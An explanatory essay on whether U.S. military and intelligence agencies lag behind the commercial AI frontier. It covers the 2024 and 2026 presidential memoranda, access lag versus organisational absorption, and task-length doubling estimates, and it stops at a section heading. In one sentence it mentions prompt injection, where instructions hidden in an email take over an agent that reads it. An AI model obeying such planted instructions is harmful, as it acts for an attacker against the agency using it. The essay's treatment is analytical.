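# Is frontier AI leaving the U.S. national security enterprise behind, and how could the gap be closed?

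## How frontier AI came to be built outside government

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The best-known examples are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. One model can write software, summarize documents, translate, and answer questions in most fields. Private companies, often called frontier labs, build these models and sell access to almost anyone who pays. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models, and frontier models are increasingly concentrated in a small number of organizations.

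The U.S. military and intelligence agencies are customers of these companies. Since at least 2024, officials under a Democratic and then a Republican president have warned that the agencies adopt new models too slowly. Those who share this concern disagree about the problem. Some hold that the agencies fall further behind with every release. Others think the agencies have adequate access to the models but lack the data, training and procedures to make much use of them. Another worry is that an agency in a hurry will rely on a model before anyone there knows how it fails.

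### The builders and the buyers

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. That standard rises as models improve, so an agency still using a frontier model it bought two years ago may no longer have one.

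Frontier models are also defined by their generality, which changes how agencies buy them. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts them with the AI of the preceding decade, which mostly did one job at a time, such as recognising faces or voices. An agency could buy a face-recognition system for the office that needed one, but a frontier model is of some use to nearly every office, so no single office is the obvious owner.

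Companies came to dominate the field largely because competing is so expensive. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power behind notable models has grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022. The makers of the most capable models also increasingly withhold their training code, dataset size and parameter count (parameters are the numerical values a model learns in training). As a result, a government buyer often knows less about how a model was made than it would about an aircraft engine.

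The buyers are known collectively as the national security enterprise. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines this as the Department of Defense, the Intelligence Community, and any other agency that builds or runs national security systems or otherwise has a role in national security. The Department of Defense is the Pentagon, which the current administration also calls the Department of War. The Intelligence Community is made up of 18 organizations, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic eavesdropping and code-breaking. National security systems are, broadly, the computers and networks that carry classified information or that military and intelligence operations depend on. The last part of the definition is broad, and President Trump addressed the memorandum to the Secretaries of State, the Treasury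 and Energy and the director of the FBI, among others. The Pentagon alone has about three million civilian and military staff.

### The usual order, reversed

In the twentieth century, the government usually developed strategic technologies first. It paid for the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project, owned the plants and the weapons, and after the war made knowledge of how to build the bomb secret by law. In the mid-1950s the CIA paid Lockheed to build the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane whose value came to depend on the institutions that interpreted its photographs. Biden's memorandum also credits national security institutions with pioneering radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion.

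Private firms did much of this work too. DuPont built and ran the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and Lockheed was a private company then, as it is now. But the federal government funded the work and decided who else could have the product. That has changed with AI. Public money supported some of the early academic research, but private investment and commercial customers made the models now on sale possible, and the companies decide when to release them based on the market.

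Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, repeatedly compared AI with atomic weapons, space and the internet. In an interview with Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), three days before he left office, he said AI differed from them because its development sits outside government and the system of security clearances. Biden's memorandum describes a shift in the field that happened "mostly outside of Government", with the computing power and much of the expertise in private hands.

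In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as one of the largest customers of a technology that it did not design, cannot replicate and cannot easily walk away from. "Cannot replicate" is a judgement about money and talent, not law, since Trump's memorandum lets agencies develop AI internally when commercial products don't meet their needs.

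Because of this reversal, the government has to keep up with a schedule it does not set, and it gets no period of exclusive access by default. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power*, from Foreign Affairs (2026), argues that firms and academics will continue to make most of the AI-driven discoveries that matter for security, and that these discoveries will also spread quickly to rivals. On this view, Washington has a short window to turn a discovery into a working capability before others do.

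### From commercial release to an analyst's screen

A member of the public can use a new model within minutes of its release. An intelligence analyst or staff officer who wants to use it on sensitive material has to wait for several other people to act. In practice, agencies can work on some of the steps below at the same time.

The company needs a contract or a subcontract. The contract sets the price, what the agency may do with the model, and what the company may change or switch off. These clauses have led to a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that the principles in Trump's memorandum will probably become contract requirements.

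Sensitive government work cannot go to the commercial servers that ordinary customers use over the internet. It goes to a government cloud, which consists of data centres, often a commercial provider's, that serve government customers separately and under government security rules. The networks for classified work have no connection to the public internet, so someone must bring in and install a copy of each new version of the model, whereas commercial customers get an upgrade when the company switches it on.

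Hosting also creates a risk for the company. The copy contains the model's weights, the trained values that make it work, and anyone who stole them could run the model without paying for its training. Biden's memorandum classes weights among the "critical technical artifacts" that foreign intelligence services would want.

Before the system goes live, it needs a formal security approval called an authority to operate. A responsible official reviews how the system handles data, who can get into it and what could go wrong, and then accepts the remaining risk. The approval covers a particular system in a particular setting. A second agency may accept the first one's approval, which officials call reciprocity, or run its own review. Testing whether the model does the intended job well is separate from the security review and takes additional time.

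The approval also applies only up to a certain Impact Level, the Pentagon's grade for how sensitive the data on a cloud system may be. IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data and IL6 covers secret data; officials and journalists use IL7 for top secret. A model that staff can use at IL5 may be unavailable on the secret network, so an official's announcement that a model is "available" to the Pentagon is incomplete unless it gives the level.

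Staff then need accounts. The Pentagon provides them mainly through GenAI.mil, a department-wide portal to commercial models, so each office does not have to arrange its own access. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that officials announced on 31 August 2026 the addition of ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

The last step is connecting the model to the agency's data, which is easy to overlook because a model will answer questions without it. A newly installed model has no access to the agency's maintenance logs, intelligence reports or personnel files. Whoever controls those records has to agree to share them, and someone else has to build the link. The people who control the records may have a sound security reason to hesitate. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*,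 Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom describes a hypothetical organization that gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. When a user asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the answer is a list of military weak points that no single source contained. Lee sells security products and so has an interest in raising this concern, but classification officers knew long before AI that a compilation can be more sensitive than its parts.

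### Three directives, 2024 to 2026

Biden signed his memorandum, known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. It set three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to use powerful AI for national security, with safeguards; and to build a stable international framework for governing it. The memorandum ran to nearly 40 pages, plus a classified annex, and gave agencies a long list of tasks. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence were to set up a working group on AI procurement within 30 days. Agencies using AI on national security systems were to speed up its "responsible approval". The AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department, became the labs' main point of contact for voluntary testing before release. A companion framework prohibited some uses and required minimum risk practices for "high-impact" ones, with waivers where the rules would unacceptably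 impede critical operations.

In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, delivered at the National Defense University to present the memorandum, Sullivan (2024) had already warned that without faster and broader deployment the country risked "squandering our hard-earned lead", as FedScoop reported. He also argued that safety rules would help agencies move faster, because people who are unsure whether a tool is reliable hesitate to use it. CSIS added that staff who do not know the rules fear breaking one. CSIS was less hopeful about hiring, contracting and security approval, where experts had long ago identified the barriers and agencies had struggled to remove them.

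The Pentagon issued its own AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as one of three coordinated memoranda, which Secretary Pete Hegseth followed with a speech on 12 January. In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" force. Hegseth refocused the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI, on seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil, and told it to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. He also created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

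The obstacles Hegseth named closely match the steps above. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he lists data sharing, authority to operate, test and evaluation, and contracting, and says the department now treats them as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The Department of War gave the military services 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data, and anyone who refuses a CDAO request for data must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days.

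Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It applies to the whole enterprise, and it rescinded and replaced NSM-25 along with the guidance that went with it. The White House organized the policy around four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals "without delay".
- Adaptation: they are to fit commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers to their own missions, and to customize or build systems where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
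- Assurance: the systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no company or adversary may be able to disable or materially alter one without the government's approval.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

Most of the rest of the memorandum sets deadlines. Within 90 days, agencies had to produce a new governance policy for AI on national security systems, an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and a plan for access to computing power. By the 120-day deadline, 3 October 2026, they had to produce revised procurement processes, a training curriculum and common testing methods, among other things. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

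Accounts differ on how sharp a break this was. The White House's *Fact Sheet* accuses NSM-25 of burdening adoption with "ideological mandates" and of fostering dependence on single vendors. The text of NSM-25 does not support the charge about vendors, though practice may have differed, since Biden asked for procurement changes that would give the government "access to a wide range of AI systems" in a competitive market. In his half of the Nguyen and Horowitz article, Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, finds more continuity than change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) sees a real shift, since Trump kept the language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped several layers of review before deployment. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, regards the civil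 liberties language as lip service. The two presidents wanted much the same speed of adoption but differed over how much checking should come first.

### Three gaps under one name

In the section on procurement, the White House orders agencies to close the "capability gap" between the AI that anyone can buy and the AI that national security staff can use. Small Wars Journal reads this as a tacit admission that classification and procurement have left military users behind the commercial market. That seems fair, though the clause doesn't quantify the gap, and people in the same debate also use "gap" for at least two other comparisons.

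The gap to be closed is between the models that AI companies have released and those that agency staff may use on their work networks. Its natural measure is access lag, the time between a model's public release and its arrival on such a network. Faster contracts and approvals shorten this lag.

Agencies can also trail private firms in absorption, meaning the data, training, procedures and decisions that turn access to a model into changed work. A bank and an intelligence agency might get the same model on the same day, and a year later the bank might have reorganized its work around it while the agency used it to edit emails. Quicker procurement does little to close this gap, which the curriculum and the orders on data sharing are meant to address.

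The comparison with rivals, above all China, is about whether another country's military and intelligence services are putting AI to use faster than America's. The answer doesn't follow from either of the other comparisons. An agency can lag well behind Silicon Valley and still be ahead of its foreign counterpart, which has its own secrecy rules and bureaucracy. The Department of War took roughly this position in its January strategy. It claimed a lead over adversaries in integrating AI, without giving evidence, and a few pages later warned of the danger of working with models "months or years old".

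Official documents tend to move from the government's slow adoption of AI to the risk of falling behind rivals. Biden warned that if the government did not use AI responsibly and quickly enough, it risked losing ground to strategic competitors. Trump's memorandum blames earlier administrations for slow adoption, then turns in the next sentence to competitors who "continued to develop and deploy" their own systems. Both arguments depend on rivals absorbing AI faster than the United States, which slow U.S. adoption alone does not establish.

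## The case that security agencies are being left behind

People in both parties make this case, though they compare the government with different things. Lizka Vaintrob compares it with private companies in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, who headed the Pentagon's policy office under Biden, and Jim Mitre, of the research organization RAND, compare it with China. They argue that Beijing's fusion of civilian and military industry gives it a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into military capability. The America First Policy Institute, founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, says in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that Washington has been "dangerously behind on AI" for years, and praises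 his second administration for moving faster.

Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan made a bipartisan version of the case in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (New York Times, 4 May 2026). Ball advised Trump's White House on AI in 2025, and Buchanan advised Biden's. They warned that AI would "overwhelm the capacity of a distracted and sclerotic U.S. government". Buchanan now advises AI and cybersecurity companies, according to the author note in Al-Ittihad's Arabic version of the essay, *الذكاء الاصطناعي والأمن القومي الأميركي*.

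None of these writers sets out the whole argument in one place, but it goes roughly like this:

- Frontier models are improving fast, often faster than experts predict.
- Security agencies work with older models than the ones companies already sell.
- The difference between an old model and a new one matters in the agencies' own work, above all in cyber operations, intelligence analysis and warning of attack.
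- A government that does not use frontier AI cannot judge what it can do, and so cannot respond well when someone else uses it.
- The gap is therefore dangerous, and it will grow.

### The evidence for each claim

The strongest evidence concerns the speed of AI progress. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan, Michaels and Withers collected forecasts that turned out too cautious. In 2022, experts and forecasters put the chance that an AI system would officially win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at between 2.3% and 8.6%. A Google system did so. Most virologists in another survey did not expect a model to outperform a top team on difficult laboratory problems until after 2030. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of the experts who took the same test.

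The claim that agencies run older models is supported more by explanations of why they would lag than by measurements of the lag. Vaintrob lists the familiar causes: too few technical staff, slow procurement, old computers and scattered data. She also argues that officials who try a new tool risk personal consequences if it fails and get little reward if it works, so waiting makes sense for them even when it is bad for the agency. Kahl and Mitre add that security agencies lack early access to the newest models, a problem that faster paperwork after a release would not fix.

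Budget law can also delay a purchase. Congress makes the Pentagon label its money as research, procurement or maintenance, a system officials call the "color of money". An AI purchase involves all three at once, because the supplier keeps changing the product while customers use it. The America First Policy Institute says such purchases wait for months, and sometimes fall through, because they seem to need three kinds of money.

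Models also need chips to run on, and classified networks have few. In 2025, according to the same brief, U.S. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, obtained 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer said he knew of no one else in the department with as much computing capability on classified networks, though he might not have known what the intelligence agencies had. Commercial operators were then building sites with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

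Vaintrob's figures, though, tell us little about security agencies. She cites job advertisements, in which private employers were four times as likely as public ones to seek AI skills, and surveys of public-sector workers. In one survey, by Amazon's cloud business, 12% of 839 technology managers in government, education, nonprofits and health care said their organization had adopted generative AI. Amazon sells cloud services to such organizations, and few of the respondents are likely to have handled secrets. Vaintrob says she pays more attention to civilian agencies, which she thinks are especially slow. The footnotes to *The AI Adoption Gap* cite a Brookings count in which the Pentagon accounted for 82% of the $675 million that federal agencies had committed to AI contracts by August 2023. Spending is a poor guide to how old an agency's models are, but on these figures the security agencies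 could well be further ahead than the rest of the government.

Cyber operations are the best example of why a model's age matters. In the Al-Ittihad version, Ball and Buchanan write that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model have found flaws in basic software that had gone unnoticed through decades of use. Such a model could break into the systems that run power grids, hospitals and banks. They argue that if China had built Mythos first, it would have used the model to look for weaknesses in U.S. government systems and infrastructure.

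Defenders search for the same flaws to repair them. An attacker with a better model will find some flaws that the defender's model cannot, and the defender will not know they exist. The harm is also hard to undo, because an intruder who gets in during a six-month lag may still be there after the agency upgrades.

The case is less clear in intelligence analysis. Much of analysts' use of models is for translation and summary, which a year-old model may do nearly as well as a new one. A newer model helps more with longer work, such as following one shipping company through several thousand reports.

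Kahl and Mitre want the government to watch AI development in Silicon Valley and China closely so that neither surprises it. Intelligence agencies call this kind of work "warning", which means spotting an attack or a foreign breakthrough in time to act. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, writing from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, argue that the country planned its present defence programme before capable AI existed, and that the programme cannot protect it from AI-enabled threats without entirely new elements. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, criticized officials in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, for waiting for a future all-powerful AI when today's systems, brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, already matter.

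### Judging a technology without using it

Egan and colleagues call AI risk "a public problem in private hands" because AI companies hold most of the expertise and decide how much to disclose. Google promised in 2024 to report publicly on what its systems could do, but after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it took three weeks to publish a brief description and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. An official who relied on those documents would have learned what the model could do later than people who were already using it.

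The companies also need the government. They lack classified knowledge about nuclear weapons, so Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the U.S. nuclear stockpile, to test whether its models reveal dangerous information.

None of this necessarily requires an agency to use frontier AI in its daily work. A small office of specialists could test each new model and report to the rest of the government, and CNAS's main proposal is to strengthen an office of that kind, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ball and Buchanan's essay is likewise mostly about overseeing AI. They ask for independent audits of the labs and tighter controls on chip exports, and mention only in passing that they both pressed the government to use more AI when they worked there. Their essay supports the claim that Washington cannot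 keep up with AI as a regulator, but it is weaker evidence that analysts need newer models.

A laboratory test shows whether a model can find a software flaw, but probably not that it garbles an agency's abbreviations or that staff stop checking its work after a month. Vaintrob also argues that an agency without experienced users cannot compare rival products or supervise a supplier, and so ends up depending on what the supplier tells it. On defence, Egan and colleagues similarly argue that the government has to see new abilities early to deploy them quickly and responsibly.

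### How much an old model costs

A rough calculation shows how large the gap could be. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every D months, and an agency's model is L months older than the best one. The agency has missed L/D doublings, so the best model can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the agency's can.

Researchers have measured D. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of about seven months over 2019 to 2025, but only 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated 4.2 months, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council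 on Foreign Relations, cites two studies that also found about four months since 2024. Seven months is therefore the long-run pace, four is a reasonable figure for recent years, and three is the fast end.

| Age of the agency's model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 16 |

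If the length of the jobs AI models can do doubles every four months, and the newest model can do a job that takes a skilled person eight hours, a model from a year earlier can do one that takes an hour. A one-month lag matters very little at any of these speeds. If the Pentagon met Hegseth's 30-day target, this part of the problem would almost disappear.

Vaintrob argues that if AI improves faster than linearly, a fixed lag in time becomes a growing gap in capability. This is true of the difference in capability, but the ratio grows only if the lag lengthens or progress speeds up. If an agency stays twelve months behind and the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the agency's model can complete one-hour tasks when the newest model can complete eight-hour ones. A year later the figures are eight hours and 64. The difference has grown from seven hours to 56, but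 the newest model's tasks are still eight times as long. According to METR's figures, progress has sped up, so the ratio for an agency that stayed a year behind would have risen from about 3 at the older pace to 8 or more at the recent one.

The lag could also grow. Vaintrob expects that agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, will be especially hard to deploy in government. The America First Policy Institute reports that some agencies are already delaying or dropping agent projects because they lack a clear security standard. They have reason to be cautious, because an attacker can hide instructions in an ordinary email and take over an agent that reads it. But a model can complete long tasks only when it can act as an agent, by running code and opening files. An agency that installs the newest model but only lets it chat gets little of the benefit shown in the table.

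Task length does not measure military value. McGuire says that at the current rate the best models will be 250 times "more capable" by the 2028 election, which is about eight doublings of task length. Nobody has shown that a model able to work eight times as long produces intelligence eight times as good, and it might be no better at translating a cable. In other work the ratio understates the difference. If breaking into a network takes ten hours of connected steps, a model that loses its way after two hours fails at the whole job.

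METR's measure also counts a model as able to do a task that it fails half the time, which few commanders would accept. The results depend on the test used, too. Egan and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, from March 2023, could do tasks of five minutes and that GPT-5, from August 2025, could do tasks of two hours and 17 minutes, about 27 times as long. METR's January 2026 table gives the same two models 3.5 minutes and 214 minutes, a ratio of about 61, and METR has since cut some recent results by up to 20%. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that level in the spring. The calculation can show that a month's lag is trivial and a year's is not, but I would not trust it for much more precision than that.

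### When the best model is not for sale

Measuring access lag from public release made sense when companies sold their best model to everyone on the same day, but they no longer always do so for cyber work. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rates it as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests.

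An agency could therefore install the public version of Astra the day it came out, record no lag, and still lack the abilities that matter most to its cyber teams. Hegseth's 30-day target would not help, because the 30 days start with a public release and the full version has not had one. Access to the full version depends on whether the company, or an agreement between the company and the government, puts the agency on the list.

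Restricted release benefits agencies on a company's list of trusted users, which can use abilities that the public and most foreign services cannot buy, as the NSA has with Anthropic's Mythos. An agency left off the list may wait indefinitely and may not know exactly what it is missing. Restricted release therefore strengthens Kahl and Mitre's complaint about early access, which they made when the best models were mostly sold openly. It also makes the gap harder to measure from outside, since the companies do not usually publish their lists.

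### Waiting for a crisis

Vaintrob's most distinctive argument is that slow adoption now makes reckless adoption later more likely. In her account, pressure to automate builds while an agency holds back, until something goes badly wrong or a president loses patience. The agency then has to bring in powerful systems within weeks, with little time for testing and few staff who understand them. She expects fewer suppliers by then, which would weaken the government's bargaining position, and more autonomous models, which would be more dangerous to deploy untested. On this view, starting early with modest tools would make adoption safer as well as faster.

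Critics say the essay relies on speculation where its argument needs evidence. It cites no case in which gradual adoption proved safer than rapid adoption. They also find it odd that a conspicuous AI failure would lead the government to rush to use more AI.

The second objection is easier to answer, because the failure need not involve AI failing. Foreign hackers might use a frontier model to break into government networks, or an agency might miss an attack that a better system could have flagged. Either event would make existing methods look hopeless and leave officials desperate to show that they are modernizing.

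The FBI's experience after the attacks of 11 September 2001 supports Vaintrob's claim that a crisis leads to haste and that haste can go badly. The bureau sped up a computer modernization programme that was already under way, then in 2005 abandoned the programme's new case-management system, Virtual Case File, after spending about $170 million. The example gives much weaker support to her claim that going slowly is safer, because the replacement, Sentinel, also arrived years late even though the bureau began it under less pressure. The risk she describes seems plausible, but she has not shown that it is large.

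Her fallback plan, in case the government waits too long, is to prepare outside it, with teams of experts ready to join agencies at short notice and tools tested in advance. A LessWrong commenter on *The AI Adoption Gap* pointed out that an agency would still have to adopt whatever the outsiders had prepared, with the same approvals, purchasing rules and staff training that already make it slow. Standby experts could probably save some time on testing, but they could not sign an authority to operate.

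Vaintrob wrote in April 2025 that the gap could stop widening if the government made adoption a top priority, AI progress stalled, or the government took more direct control of AI development. Progress has not stalled since, but the White House and the Pentagon have both ordered faster adoption, so her forecast of a widening gap now depends partly on whether agencies carry out those orders.

One objection is that a few months' delay in getting a model may matter little to the military. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, an article on competition with China, calls a lead of a few months in models "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. The same reasoning should apply to a delay. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are "good enough"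 the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them fastest and connects them to operational data. He now works for a security company, Binary Defense, and has an interest in the subject, but his point is fair. Cyber teams are the most likely exception, because a team that already searches code for flaws can give a better model the same code on the day it arrives. An army division has to rewrite its plans and retrain its staff before a better model changes anything it does.

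## The case that agencies lack absorption, not access

In an interview with ChinaTalk, former Pentagon AI official Garrett Berntsen uses the U-2 to explain why a better model may change little. The spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962. Berntsen credits the aircraft and how quickly government and industry built it, but analysts at the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) still had to work out what the pictures showed. They enlarged the film, laid the prints out on the floor and went over them with magnifying glasses, checking the shape of a missile or the paint on a truck against manuals and reports on Soviet weapons. President Kennedy saw the result on 16 October, two days after the flight.

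Berntsen thinks agencies have access to AI models but lack what they need to put them to use. "APIs alone are not enough," he says, referring to the connections that let an organization's software call a model. He gives an example from Army logistics, where he once worked. The rules for some supply systems require sergeants to update a form only once a week, so a commander who asks on Friday what is in stock may get Monday's figures, however good the model is. To get daily figures, someone has to rewrite the rule and then persuade what Berntsen guesses are 10,000 to 20,000 supply sergeants to enter data more often, in systems that he says are hard to use. He sees more progress in tools that show commanders the whole battlefield than in logistics, personnel and finance.

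According to GovConWire, he was the Pentagon's deputy chief digital and AI officer before he joined Accenture Federal Services in May 2025. He is now chief AI officer at the company, which sells agencies the integration work he says they need and sponsored the episode.

The history of the U-2 fits his argument a little less neatly than he suggests. The CIA had photo interpreters before it had the plane, and President Eisenhower did not set up NPIC until January 1961, more than four years after the U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union. By then, a small CIA team had already used U-2 photographs to cast doubt on the "bomber gap", the fear that Moscow was building far more long-range bombers than the United States. A few specialists could therefore make good use of the aircraft almost at once, before the large institution existed. Jordan Schneider, who conducted the interview, also points out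 that the government knew what it wanted the U-2 to do and so could prepare for the photographs, whereas no agency decides what the next commercial model will be good at.

### Who gains from a military invention

Political scientists have tried to explain why the country that invents a military technology is often not the one that profits from it. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) applies his own explanation, adoption-capacity theory, to AI. In this theory, adopting an innovation takes money and organizational change. The cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether commercial customers help pay for the technology. Organizational change is hardest when the innovation disrupts what a military regards as its main job or threatens its highest-status people, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Expensive innovations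 that fit existing habits therefore help rich, established powers, while cheap ones that disrupt those habits give younger or more flexible forces a chance to overtake them.

Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but the British were the world's best at fighting with battleships and saw the carrier mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. He makes a similar point about railways, rifles and the telegraph. Every European country had them by the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move and direct large forces quickly.

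If the theory holds for frontier models, money should matter less than organization. Companies have already paid to train the models, and running one takes far less computing than training it, so the main difference between militaries would be organizational change. But Horowitz was writing in 2018 about narrow AI, systems that do one task, and he treated easy commercial spread as only one possibility. If the most valuable military AI came from secret research, or needed more computing than most countries could afford, the first country to have it would keep its advantage for longer.

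Horowitz does not expect every use of AI to be hard to absorb. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out objects in drone video, was comparatively easy to adopt because it did not threaten prestigious jobs or change how the services fight. He contrasts it with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The military did not fund its production, which Horowitz blames on bureaucratic resistance. On this reasoning, a model that summarizes reports should be fairly easy for an intelligence office to adopt, while one that drafts a general's battle plan should meet more resistance.

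The weak point is measurement. Horowitz tested the theory on terrorist groups, using a group's age as a proxy for its flexibility. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, critics thought size was a better indicator. Horowitz himself warns that arguments about military culture can be circular, because it can be hard to tell whether an organization is able to adopt something until it has tried. The broader case for absorption has the same problem, since whenever an agency gets little from a model, someone can say the agency was not ready.

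Jeffrey Ding reaches a similar conclusion from economic history. In *Engines of Power* (2021), he and Allan Dafoe treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and depends on changes in the technologies around it. Industry got its first practical dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. A factory owner who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy, because one central engine still drove all the machines through shafts and belts. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Ding and Dafoe would not say an army had adopted electricity because it had bought one dynamo, and by the same standard, installing a frontier model does not mean an agency has adopted AI.

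In his commercial scenario, Horowitz thought that easily copied technology could narrow the gap between militaries, but Ding and Dafoe expect it to favour militaries that can draw skills, suppliers and infrastructure from a strong civilian industry. Russian forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak for its military to take full advantage of the technology. According to Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race*, the civilian economy could help with AI because recruits who already know when to use it, and when not to, need less training.

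Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies through its economy, which would give it an advantage from the start. But The Cipher Brief cites a Stanford ranking that puts the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%, against 61% for Singapore. That figure covers the civilian economy and measures only how many people use AI, which may be a poor guide to how much their work has changed.

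### Short leads and slow institutions

Ding and Horowitz's analysis covers decades, while companies release new models every few weeks. The Cipher Brief relies on that mismatch when it argues that a lead of a few months means little in military terms. It reports estimates that openly available Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) says defence programmes usually take five to ten years to go from concept to deployment, and calls the American gap in military AI institutional rather than technological. He is mostly writing about drones and other weapons, though, and an office can open a new model in a portal it already uses without a ten-year programme.

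The benefit of cutting an agency's access lag from six months to one therefore depends on how long the office then needs to put the model to use.

| Time needed to absorb the model | Total wait with a six-month lag | Total wait with a one-month lag | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 4 months | 56% |
| 12 months | 18 months | 13 months | 28% |
| 5 years | 66 months | 61 months | 8% |

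The figures are illustrative, but they show why a cyber team and an army division could reasonably disagree about the value of a 30-day target. They also apply only to the first model an office absorbs. Clean data, working connections and trained staff mostly carry over to the next model, so an office that has them can use it soon after it arrives. NPIC's interpreters, for example, could read photographs from satellites as well as from the U-2. Access lag therefore matters more after an agency has reorganized. If an agency waited until its data was in order to speed up approvals, slow approvals would then delay its use of new models.

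Pilot projects that don't lead to wider use are better evidence for the absorption argument than historical analogies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* places the Pentagon among the large organizations caught in a "scaling trap", where pilots produce impressive results and then fail to spread. If a model works well in a pilot but isn't adopted more widely, its quality is probably not the obstacle. But pilots tend to have enthusiastic staff and extra help from the supplier, so the model may have looked better than it was.

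Joshua Marcuse gives a different reason for worrying less about who has the best model. In CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), he predicts that any lab's performance lead will probably be short-lived and that the lasting contest will be over chips, electricity, data centres and networks. He says defence demand for computing far exceeds even optimistic forecasts of government supply. He recommends that the Pentagon move away from separate government clouds and find secure ways to use ordinary commercial infrastructure.

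Marcuse is director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, and Google rents out such infrastructure. His argument also supports Berntsen's less than it first seems to, because he believes the Pentagon is already ahead of most large companies in the speed and scale of its AI adoption, judging largely by how many people use GenAI.mil. A shortage of computing is also closer to an access problem than an absorption one, since even an office with tidy data and well-trained staff cannot use a model without chips to run it on.

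### Laser-guided bombs and battle networks

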